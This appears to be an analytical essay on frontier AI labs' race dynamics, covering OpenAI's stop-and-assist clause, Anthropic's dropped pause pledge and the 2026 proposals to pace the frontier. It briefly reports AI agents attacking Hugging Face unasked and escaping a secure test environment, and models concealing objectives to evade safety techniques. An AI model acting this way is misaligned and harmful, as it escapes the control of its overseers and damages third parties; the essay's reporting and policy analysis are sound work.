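OpenAI's defenders can also argue that without it, Google might have reached AGI alone, with nobody in a position to object. According to Windows Central's *OpenAI started as a "countervailing force" to Google*, Kokotajlo claims that Hassabis planned to be an "AGI dictator". Kokotajlo joined OpenAI long after its founding, and Musk and Sutskever had expressed much the same fear in their emails, so his claim adds little independent evidence about Hassabis. Mallaby's account of Hassabis's early hope for a single team without competitors is stronger support, although wanting to build AGI alone is very different from wanting to rule.

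Yudkowsky's "spirit of cooperation" and Musk's "one mind to rule the world" may describe the same situation. In 2015 one group led the field, and a small circle of people hoped it would be careful. Whether someone saw this as a monopoly or as a chance to avoid a race depended on whether they trusted that group. Both descriptions hold only if the situation would have lasted, which is doubtful because many other companies were already bidding for the leading researchers.

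OpenAI's defenders have difficulty arguing both that it kept Google from being alone in building AGI and that it did not start a race. If many companies would soon have been building AGI anyway, Google would not have been alone, and the world did not need OpenAI to prevent that. If Google would have been alone, OpenAI turned a field with one serious competitor into a race. Defenders can reply that the other entrants would have been worse than OpenAI, but that depends on how OpenAI has behaved. Yudkowsky has the reverse problem, because the more likely other entrants were, the less cooperation there was for OpenAI's launch to ruin.

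The fear of a single leader is also a much better reason for a second lab than for a third. Google and OpenAI were already competing by 2021, so Anthropic's founders could not claim to be preventing a monopoly. They could still argue that neither leader deserved trust, and that a third lab would make it harder for either to get away with recklessness. That argument justified the extra competition only if Anthropic made the other two more careful. Five years later, the strongest evidence that it did is a set of safety frameworks that the companies wrote for themselves.

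## Promises not to race and what became of them

A founder who joins the race for the sake of safety has to show that the new lab won't become just another competitor. OpenAI promised in 2018 to stop competing under certain conditions, and Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause if its models became too capable for its safeguards. By the end of 2026, OpenAI had left its promise out of its latest principles and Anthropic had removed its pledge to pause.

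### The stop-and-assist clause

In its Charter, OpenAI worried that late-stage AGI development might become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

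Brockman had described the attitude behind this promise a few months earlier, in his January 2018 email about the moral high ground (*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*). He wrote that OpenAI should communicate a "better red than dead" outlook, after the Cold War slogan of people who preferred communist rule to nuclear war. OpenAI was trying to build safe AGI, he said, and was not willing to destroy the world in a close race. He probably meant it, but in the same email he proposed making OpenAI more than twenty times larger to compete with Google.

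The clause applies at the right time. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race, a leader who knows how close its rivals are takes the fewest precautions when one is just behind. If that rival drops out, the leader has time to be careful, and if the leader knows in advance that this will happen, it can be careful from the start.

But the leader can rely on this only if it knows that OpenAI would consider it value-aligned, and the clause leaves that judgement to OpenAI. OpenAI would also have to estimate the progress of a competitor that keeps its best work secret, and the competitor would have to accept the help.

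It is hard to think of a rival that OpenAI would have approved. In 2018 the obvious candidate was DeepMind, but seven months before the Charter, Sutskever and Brockman had written that they feared Hassabis might create an AGI dictatorship. Founders who start a lab because they distrust the leader can keep a promise not to race only if they decide that the leader has changed or that they were wrong. In *The Clause That Can't Fire*, Herbst (2026) argues that the labs race out of fear, nearly always of each other.

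Zarkesh saw a similar difficulty at Anthropic. He writes that the more charitably the company views its competitors, the harder it is to justify its own acceleration on safety grounds, so it has a reason to keep thinking badly of them. Its employees also have a personal reason, because those who took the job out of altruism find it very uncomfortable to consider that their work may be harmful.

The clause also doesn't cover a tie. If Amodei was right in June 2026 that another year or two of scaling would bring "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", Anthropic may already meet the example trigger. But OpenAI's best model was roughly level with Claude in November, so OpenAI could reply that nobody was getting there before it did. Two labs that are level and close to AGI are in the kind of race OpenAI worried about in 2018.

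### The merger talks of November 2023

There is no public record of OpenAI invoking the clause. The closest it came to something similar was in November 2023. Its board dismissed Altman on the 17th for not being "consistently candid", and within days The Information and Reuters reported that the board had approached Amodei about replacing Altman and merging OpenAI with Anthropic, and that Amodei had declined.

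Sutskever, who was on the board, described the talks under oath in 2025 during questioning by Musk's lawyers. He recalled a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership, but did not know which side had approached the other first. He was unhappy about the idea, while other directors were more supportive. As he remembered it, the proposal went no further because Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

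The stop-and-assist clause did not apply because Anthropic was behind OpenAI at the time, though handing OpenAI to a lab with a more cautious reputation somewhat resembles stopping and assisting. There is no public account of the directors citing the clause. They had just lost their chief executive and were looking for another. Still, the episode shows that some of them could imagine trusting a rival with the company, which OpenAI's founders had never been able to do.

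It was also the first serious test of the structure OpenAI set up in 2019. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, recalls that Altman returned four days after his dismissal, following an employee revolt and huge pressure from investors, and that most of the directors who had removed him left. The board had the legal power to dismiss him but could not make the dismissal last. A board that invoked the stop-and-assist clause would have to ask the same employees and investors to give up the chance to build AGI first, a much larger sacrifice than accepting Altman's dismissal. They had all signed agreements putting the Charter ahead of their own stakes, but those agreements did little to help the board in 2023.

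### OpenAI's new principles

In April 2026 OpenAI published new principles that left out the promise (Euronews, 2026). Altman had written on his blog that month that AGI has a "ring of power" to it that "makes people do crazy things". He thought the only solution was to share the technology broadly so that nobody had the ring. OpenAI (2026) listed "democratization" first among its five principles.

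Another arrangement that depended on AGI ended at about the same time. Under its agreement with OpenAI, Microsoft would have lost its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison (2026), who traced the changes in this provision's wording over the years, noted on 27 April that the provision appeared to be gone.

By November, Altman and Brockman were describing competition as mostly good, at least commercially. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they wrote that it "drives progress, gives people choice, and helps prevent a concentration of power".

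The tone is very different from 2018, but the idea goes back to 2015, when Altman argued that many AIs would keep each other in check. Stop-and-assist makes sense for someone who mainly fears an accident in a hurried race, but it was never a good promise for someone who mainly fears domination by one company, because it would have joined the two strongest labs. OpenAI's founders had both fears and never said which should prevail if they conflicted. In 2026 the company put the fear of domination first, which allows it to keep competing.

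In the November post, OpenAI still calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. But it would lose little ground to its rivals under a limit that applied to every lab, whereas it could have lost the race by keeping the 2018 promise.

### Anthropic's early restraint

Anthropic initially held back the first Claude and most of its capabilities research. In March 2023 it wrote of this research that "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It also tried to be careful about demonstrating what its best models could do, even without publishing how they worked. This was sensible, since competitors can learn from a demonstration what is possible.

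Holding Claude back probably hurt Anthropic a good deal, because OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and became the company the public associated with AI. The delay did less to slow the race. If The Atlantic's account is right, a rumour about Anthropic's chatbot was enough to hurry OpenAI, and Anthropic released Claude once the best public models had nearly caught up. A lab that holds back only models that would advance the public frontier can release one as soon as somebody else has released a similar model.

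Critics say Anthropic's leaders privately gave early investors and staff the impression that the company would release only second-best models. Its public statements did not go that far. In 2023 it wrote that it must make every effort to keep safety research from speeding up the deployment of dangerous technology, but that too much caution would leave it studying obsolete systems. It called this "a balancing act", which left it free to change the balance.

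In March 2024, Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and advertised it as better than its competitors on most common benchmarks. By June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) put the company in "pole position" in the AI race, largely because of its early focus on business customers, though Axios thought the lead could be fleeting.

By then, Anthropic's leaders had come to see being in the lead as part of the strategy. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces an October exchange between Amodei and Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate. Calvin complained about, among other things, a comment from Anthropic that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei accepted that this could have been handled better, but wrote that the race to the top is "hugely more effective" when the company practising it is at the frontier, and that he had learned this repeatedly. In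 2023 Anthropic had worried that careful researchers would end up "far behind" the frontier, which a company in second place would not be.

### The pause commitment

In its March 2023 statement, Anthropic also said it planned to make commitments, which outsiders could check, to develop models beyond a certain capability only if they met safety standards. It made these commitments that September in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, promising to stop developing and deploying a model if it was about to reach the next capability level before the safeguards were ready.

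*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, quotes Anthropic's description of its Responsible Scaling Policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. This promise was better than OpenAI's in one respect, because Anthropic had to judge only its own models and safeguards, not whether a rival had good values.

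Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy always had an exception. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a clearly bad actor was scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The second version, published in October 2024, widened the exception considerably. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. If it did so, it would also have to invest significantly in making the case to the US government for regulation.

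From then on, the promise depended on what competitors did. But Anthropic put the exception in a footnote, and Williams and Freund write that the company failed to correct the common impression that the commitment was binding. Employees who joined because of the commitment, and advocates who cited it as a model for other companies, may have relied on a stronger promise than Anthropic had made.

### Why Anthropic removed it

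Anthropic dropped the pause commitment in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026. The company blames a collective action problem, in which everyone would benefit from restraint but nobody gains by showing it alone. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of other companies from its recommendations for the whole industry. It writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

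Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said the company felt it "wouldn't actually help anyone" to stop training models while competitors pressed ahead, according to Fortune (2026). Semafor reports that an executive similarly told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Another reason was that Anthropic had an incentive to decide that a model hadn't crossed a threshold, because declaring that it had could force the company to adopt very expensive safeguards or even to pause. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He noted that Anthropic had always been able to change the policy, though he admitted that people could easily have thought the company was committing itself irrevocably. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that Karnofsky was not at Anthropic when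 it made the original commitments.

AI labs face a collective action problem. Suppose three labs each have a model that could help a terrorist build a weapon, and the terrorist needs only one model. Each lab can truthfully say that withdrawing its model would achieve nothing, even though the danger would disappear if all three withdrew theirs. Anthropic calls this kind of reasoning "marginal risk analysis", and its new policy lets the company justify a decision this way if it openly says it is doing so.

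But other dangers grow with the number of labs. If an AI model could escape its developer's control, each lab that stops removes one place where that might happen. A lab that stops may also influence its rivals. In Gan's model, when one of three labs almost stops its capability research, the other two slow down. The scenario is invented, so the result doesn't refute Kaplan, but it shows that his claim depends on how rivals would respond, which nobody has tested. Anthropic gave up the promise because of a drawback it expected but had not yet faced. It concedes in the policy itself that the situation described there "has not yet arisen".

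Anthropic didn't lower any of its existing safeguards, and Williams and Freund came to view the new policy more favourably as they studied it. They thought Anthropic had three options: keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the exception when the time came, or drop it openly and explain why. They preferred the third because they thought honesty was better than a commitment nobody would follow. They also liked the new risk reports, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months. In them, Anthropic must acknowledge when it considers a model's risks high in absolute terms, even if other companies' models are just as dangerous. Anthropic still writes the reports itself, and outside review is required only in narrow circumstances.

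Williams and Freund note that protection against theft by states, which Anthropic's old policy would have required at a later level, is now only a recommendation for the industry. Karnofsky says the most demanding level of security isn't currently possible, and Anthropic plans ambitious research to improve its defences. But the change fits badly with Anthropic's recent arguments. Amodei's main reason for continuing to build AI is the danger of authoritarian states getting it first, and a state that stole a frontier model would have it as soon as Anthropic did.

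### When Anthropic would still delay

Anthropic kept a set of commitments that depend on its competitors. Some apply to "highly capable" models, which for now means models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | To delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
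| Every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can make that argument | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and to delay until it can |
| One competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The table does not cover a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, the situation that made the founders want a careful lab. Anthropic's promise to delay lasts only as long as its lead, like the leader's precautions in Armstrong and colleagues' model. But unlike the teams in the model, Anthropic keeps some safeguards whatever its rivals do. It also remains free to delay when the policy doesn't require it.

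Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, kept the commitments, and they may soon matter. 凤凰网's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026) describes an amended share prospectus from early November in which Anthropic warned that it might soon reach the policy's threshold for dramatic progress driven by AI. A week later, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than on current ones. The first promise in the table probably doesn't apply, because OpenAI was roughly level with Anthropic, which could hardly claim clear evidence that no competitor would soon have a similar model.

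### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic filed its original prospectus on 26 October 2026. Companies use a prospectus to list every danger they can think of, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warnings are weak evidence of how likely a disaster is but better evidence of what the company plans to do.

*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Anthropic as writing that its models produce "a large and growing share of our code" and increasingly do its research, "including our safety research". The founders had wanted a frontier model so that people could study it, but models now do some of that research themselves. A misaligned model could therefore undermine the work meant to detect misalignment. Anthropic also warned that its models had got better at evading some safety techniques, for instance by concealing their objectives, so its ability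 to measure their alignment might decline.

Anthropic was more open about speed in the November amendment. According to 凤凰网, it admitted that it had in the past noticed large increases in the pace of its own research only after they happened, and that this could happen again. It said it did not intend to let Claude design frontier models entirely by itself without effective human oversight, and was considering a further revision of the Responsible Scaling Policy to keep people in control of the process. 凤凰网 adds that sceptics may see talk of self-improving models in a prospectus as advertising.

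In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of selected parts of the prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) summarises the core of the business plan as "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement. By his account, Anthropic says it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. He also concludes that the company will not limit the pace of frontier development on its own, apart from admitting embedded evaluators. A month later, Anthropic delayed training its next model without waiting for anyone else, so either that conclusion was too strong or the company changed its mind.

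A longer stop would be much harder. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), an independent trust generally elects most of the company's directors, while the seven founders control 50.1% of the votes on other matters. But Mowshowitz notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, so the power to insist on continuing lies largely with those who would lose most by stopping.

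### What Anthropic says it gave up

Amodei replied to Calvin that Anthropic has made many choices that helped safety and cost it money. He listed its support for California's AI safety law, its strict filters against biological weapons, its delay of the model Mythos, its refusal to sell to companies based in China, and its dispute with the Pentagon. He thinks these far outweigh the decisions Calvin criticised.

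Some of the losses are easy to confirm. In February 2026 President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, after Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then declared the company a supply-chain risk, and the two were still in court over this in October. Amodei has said that cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party cost Anthropic several hundred million dollars in revenue. That is small compared with the $16.8 billion the company took in during the third quarter of 2026, but it was much smaller when it made the decision.

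This is good evidence that Anthropic will lose money for a principle, but weaker evidence that it will let competitors gain on it. Refusing to arm the Pentagon with autonomous weapons does not slow the development of more capable models, and refusing Chinese customers is meant to keep a rival behind. Anthropic gave up lead time in fewer cases, when it held back Claude in 2022, delayed Mythos, and delayed training in November 2026.

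Calvin's list is more about speed. It includes deals for $500 billion of computing power, a team to design Anthropic's own chips, and heavy spending on using AI to accelerate AI research. Amodei replied that these steps were ordinary business and came before his call to pace the frontier. They probably are ordinary for a frontier lab, but Anthropic's founders justified starting another one by saying theirs would be different.

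### Whether the founding argument required the retreat

The founding argument starts from the premise that somebody will build powerful AI regardless. Anyone who believes this will find it hard to keep a promise to stop, since stopping would leave powerful AI to a less careful builder. Anthropic therefore dropped its pause commitment for the same reason it was founded, and OpenAI's founding reason also explains why it has never found a rival worth assisting.

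But the argument also depends on the founders building AI better than their rivals without making everyone else hurry. The promises were the main public evidence that they would do both. When Anthropic says it can't hold back unless its competitors do, it weakens the claim that its presence at the frontier makes a difference. As Amodei says, the company can still make a difference through its research, its reports and its influence on the law. In 2021, offering only those would have been a less persuasive case for adding a third competitor.

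Williams and Freund argue that if Anthropic believes only strong regulation can solve the collective action problem, it should campaign for such regulation more actively. In early 2026, its efforts seemed to them to fall short of what that belief implied. Karnofsky answered at the time that sufficient regulation didn't look likely.

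## Whether labs founded on distrust can slow down together

Amodei published an essay asking the whole industry to slow down, less than seven months after Anthropic gave up its promise to pause alone. The heads of SpaceX, OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed it within nine hours, on 12 September 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI and Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, had each begun because their founders distrusted at least one of the others in this group. Zarkesh thinks such distrust could still prevent an agreement.

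### How distrust could block an agreement

Zarkesh thinks Anthropic has a reason to keep thinking badly of its competitors, because a better opinion of them would weaken its case for staying ahead. But pacing the frontier (limiting how fast capabilities grow so that safety work can keep up) depends on that better opinion. Outside evaluators can check a great deal, but in ambiguous cases each lab will have to trust the others to keep to the spirit of the agreement. Almost any limit will also face reasonable objections, and Zarkesh thinks even Anthropic may find it hard to separate those objections from its own competitive interests.

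How much a lab expects to gain by staying ahead depends on its opinion of its rivals. Commenting on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), LessWrong user RogerDearnaley supposed that AI had about an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic built it quickly and a 60% chance if a competitor did, and argued that stopping alone would then be a bad bet. The 20-point gap is r − q in the entry condition. If Anthropic decided that its competitors' chance was 78%, the gap would shrink to 2 points and the benefit of staying ahead would fall by nine tenths, but Anthropic would still be making its rivals hurry just as much.

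Anthropic has an incentive to distrust OpenAI, but this doesn't show that the incentive has distorted its judgement. Amodei distrusted Altman before he had a company of his own to justify. Zarkesh writes that he didn't fully appreciate his own motivated reasoning until he left, which is useful testimony, but only about one person. Stronger evidence would be a case in which Anthropic refused terms from OpenAI that it would have accepted from a lab it liked.

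Distrust can also make an agreement more attractive, because a lab that thinks its rivals are reckless gains more from a rule that restrains them. The United States and the Soviet Union signed nuclear treaties without trusting each other, and relied on checking compliance instead. Zarkesh's argument is therefore strongest where labs cannot check what their rivals are doing.

### Amodei's three steps

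In July 2026, senior employees of several leading labs signed a statement about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" AI development, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. According to Fortune (2026), they wrote that the world lacked the technical and governance tools to deliberately control the pace of frontier AI development, and they asked the US government to support an international effort to build those tools.

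Amodei gave two reasons for going further in September. Since about the summer, AI had been advancing much faster because it was helping to build its own successors. OpenAI's agents had also attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although nobody had asked them to. He worried that in 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He proposed three steps:

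1. Each frontier company admits embedded evaluators, who report incidents and verify that it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

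Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its rivals. This step does the most to overcome distrust, because competitors would no longer have to take Anthropic's word for what it was doing.

Amodei still rejects the pause that Musk and others called for in 2023, because he thinks developers could not have learned enough from the models of the time to make it useful. He now believes that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. His objection to the 2023 pause is fair when applied to research, but the July signatories said that governance tools were missing too. Governments and companies could have worked on inspections and antitrust rules in 2023 without advanced models to study.

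### The responses on 12 September

According to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, Musk quoted the essay an hour after it appeared and wrote "Dario is right". Ninety minutes later Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". In an interview released the same day, he said OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Constantin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that Altman also said OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators.

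Making these statements required little sacrifice. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that the statements were another bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that favour the companies they are supposed to restrain.

Besides posting messages, the labs had been talking to each other despite their distrust. A few days later, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026).

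### OpenAI's pauses and its disclosure

In August, before Amodei's essay, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, the part of training that works by trial and error. On 26 September, Fortune reported that OpenAI's agents had again escaped a secure test environment and that the company was pausing training a second time. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that the second pause covered its most capable models and lasted from 20 September to 1 October.

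OpenAI was dealing with its own failures, so the second pause is little evidence of whether it trusted its rivals. But the pause shows that a frontier lab can stop its most important work for eleven days without a promise from other labs to wait.

OpenAI's next step was more clearly cooperative. On 22 November its chief scientist published the pretraining loss of its models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). In pretraining, a model learns to predict text, and the loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how poorly it does so. Pachocki acknowledged that the figures would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent.

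He also proposed common limits, based on loss and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. According to a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), he expects further transformative capabilities when loss falls to between 0.68 and 0.70. The sevenfold acceleration that METR found in OpenAI's data leaves rival companies little time to negotiate such limits. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) puts the old rate of decline at about 0.022 a year and the new one at about 0.156. At the new rate, models would cross Pachocki's range in about seven weeks, compared with eleven months at the old rate.

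Zarkesh calls the disclosure "a true olive branch", because labs guard this information closely and OpenAI had no assurance that anyone would reciprocate. He adds that OpenAI may also believe a limit based on loss would suit it. Davidmanheim describes one way it could. Anthropic divides text into more tokens than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. In a simple comparison, Anthropic's models would therefore look closer to the limit than equally good OpenAI models.

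Labs that agreed to slow down by limiting pre-training perplexity would need a shared dataset for comparing their models. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could fairly easily prepare one. They worry more about cheating. A very capable model that never wrote the letter Z would have an infinite loss on ordinary text, and a lab could hide its progress with a subtler version of the same trick. Auditors would therefore have to inspect the lab's training methods and data. A lab might also reach dangerous capabilities by improving a model after pretraining, which a perplexity limit would not cover.

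According to the same analysis, if a limit covers training but not research, each lab accumulates better methods that it has agreed not to use. A lab that broke the agreement could then advance very quickly, so the longer the limit lasted, the more its rivals would have to fear from a breach. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal because it would gain some time and the labs could improve the rules later.

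### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

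In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project estimates that Anthropic's delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though it thinks this figure is slightly too low. The effect is small because the company's other research continues in the meantime, which lets it start in January with better methods than it had in November.

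Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tested both ideas with the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so its results are not independent of Lifland's.

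| Measure | Lifland's estimate of the median delay | Gould and Bostock's estimate of the delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities | – |
| 14-day wait for each new model | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research; 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work | 37 days |
| 60-day wait (60–90 days for Lifland) | About 2 months; 3.5–5 months | 126 days |

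The estimates assume that companies keep observing the waiting periods as AI accelerates. Even then, none of these measures would provide the extra year or two that Amodei wants. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the 14-day wait to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving through fog near the Grand Canyon. But a voluntary wait also lets a company test the method, and a law could later require a longer wait from every company.

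A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and would use its computers for something else. Outsiders cannot easily tell, but Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who could find out whether the delay was real.

### What the autumn shows about distrust

These events do not fit the strongest version of Zarkesh's worry, that labs founded on distrust cannot cooperate at all. OpenAI shared sensitive information with its competitors, and Anthropic gave its competitors time. By Zarkesh's own account, Anthropic has also moved many researchers from capabilities to safety.

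But each company chose its own concession and could stop making it. A binding limit would be harder to accept, because it might hurt one lab more than another. OpenAI has proposed a limit on loss, while Amodei's most specific proposal is a waiting period. Each may sincerely prefer its own idea, or may favor it because it would hurt it less. Two companies that trusted each other could have the same disagreement, so it is not good evidence that distrust is the obstacle. A more useful test would be how Anthropic responds to a limit that suits OpenAI better.

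### The antitrust dispute

American competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to compete less. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warned that the law could deter labs from working together on safety even when doing so was clearly beneficial. In his September essay, Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a law before starting.

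Four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September. They alleged that the companies had illegally agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, and asked for triple damages and an injunction. Stan notes that the subscribers relied on public statements and press reports, not leaked documents, and did not claim that the safety concerns were fake. They treated Amodei's request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk, and Altman's refusal to wait as proof of intent.

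The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own but object to a joint decision to do so, arguing that a competitive market encourages responsibility. Musk, who now heads one of the companies being sued, argued similarly in 2023 that competition makes companies honest.

The companies' request for an antitrust exemption has found little sympathy in Washington. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would give them one, Huamani reports. Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, doubted that they were sincere in asking for both regulation and an exemption (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", an attempt to keep out competitors (Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing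 of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and propose other ways to organise safety talks.

They may be right that the companies don't need a broad exemption. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves them more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. But a coordinated pause is a harder case than shared testing. A writer in Lawfare says it raises the legal problem most sharply, and quotes a leading company as expecting to slow down or pause if others at the frontier verifiably did so too. Antitrust law could keep the labs from agreeing on a limit even if they trusted each other, but it can't explain a lab's reluctance to slow down alone.

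### Who has not joined

Google DeepMind has joined the talks, and Hassabis has endorsed Amodei's general approach. Hassabis was more guarded than Altman, writing that "the details need working through". His statement did not commit Google to any particular limit.

Meta's position is less clear. Fortune listed Meta alongside Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI in its coverage of the July letter. But Zuckerberg was not among the executives who endorsed Amodei's essay on 12 September, and the lawsuit does not name Meta. Parekh (2026) reports in *'All Together Now' in AI* that Nadella of Microsoft agreed with the proposal. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells the chips that AI labs use, had dissented two days earlier.

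Berkowitz found no similar change of attitude in China. China called the proposal a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*. The accusation is understandable, because Amodei wants China to cooperate on safety while the United States continues to restrict China's access to advanced chips. Zarkesh thinks Anthropic's hawkish views have hampered international cooperation. But the disagreement over chips has not prevented all cooperation. In his November essay, Amodei welcomed a new hotline on which the two governments can report AI incidents.

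The American labs could slow down for a while without China. Amodei says their models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so that is about the most time they could use without falling behind. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, so an international agreement is probably necessary. He recommends pausing AI research as soon as possible to show China that the United States is serious, then negotiating. If the talks failed because China was determined to race, he would have developers resume as slowly as they could without losing.

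### Why these companies should set the pace

Karpf asks why the AI industry should decide how to slow down, though he doesn't object to slowing down. He argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, which could revise them if they hindered it. He also notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing.

Karpf's most specific objection is to the evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors are there because the government requires it. Karpf asks who would pay the evaluators at Anthropic. If people with a stake in the company paid them well, they would not be independent. If they earned a fifth of what the staff around them earned, they would eventually apply for jobs there. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's auditing of the energy company Enron, whose fraud the auditor failed to stop.

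Amodei answers that he is asking for legislation. His November outline would make evaluators compulsory and require testing by government agencies or organisations they license. It would also let the government block dangerous models, including those a company was still training or using internally. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that federal law should mostly be a minimum that states can exceed, and that obeying it should not protect companies from being sued for harm.

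This answers much of Karpf's complaint, because Anthropic could not revise a law whenever it became inconvenient. It doesn't fully answer his concern about influence, since Anthropic would still have helped choose what the law measured. Legislators can reduce that influence by taking advice from people with no stake in a lab, and they could adopt pacing without Amodei's version of it. Trump rejected the calls for regulation in September, but the White House has since recommended, in an accord on superintelligence, steps similar to embedded evaluators.

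### Whether AI can be slowed

Altman wrote in 2015 that people almost definitely couldn't stop AI, and Amodei still calls stopping it "infeasible and undesirable". The founders' first premise, that somebody will build it eventually, may be true, but it doesn't follow that nobody can slow it down. Companies and governments made several attempts in 2026. In June, the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days, though it didn't restrict the research behind them. OpenAI interrupted its most advanced training, and Anthropic postponed its own, though Anthropic's delay may gain only a few days. Still, each decision showed that restraint is possible even with rivals.

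Anthropic can also argue that its place at the frontier gave it some influence over its rivals. The 2023 pause letter, which came mostly from people outside the leading labs, did not lead to a pause. In 2026, three rivals endorsed an essay by the head of a leading lab within a day. The attack on Hugging Face and the speed of recent progress probably had a lot to do with those endorsements, so the comparison is only suggestive.

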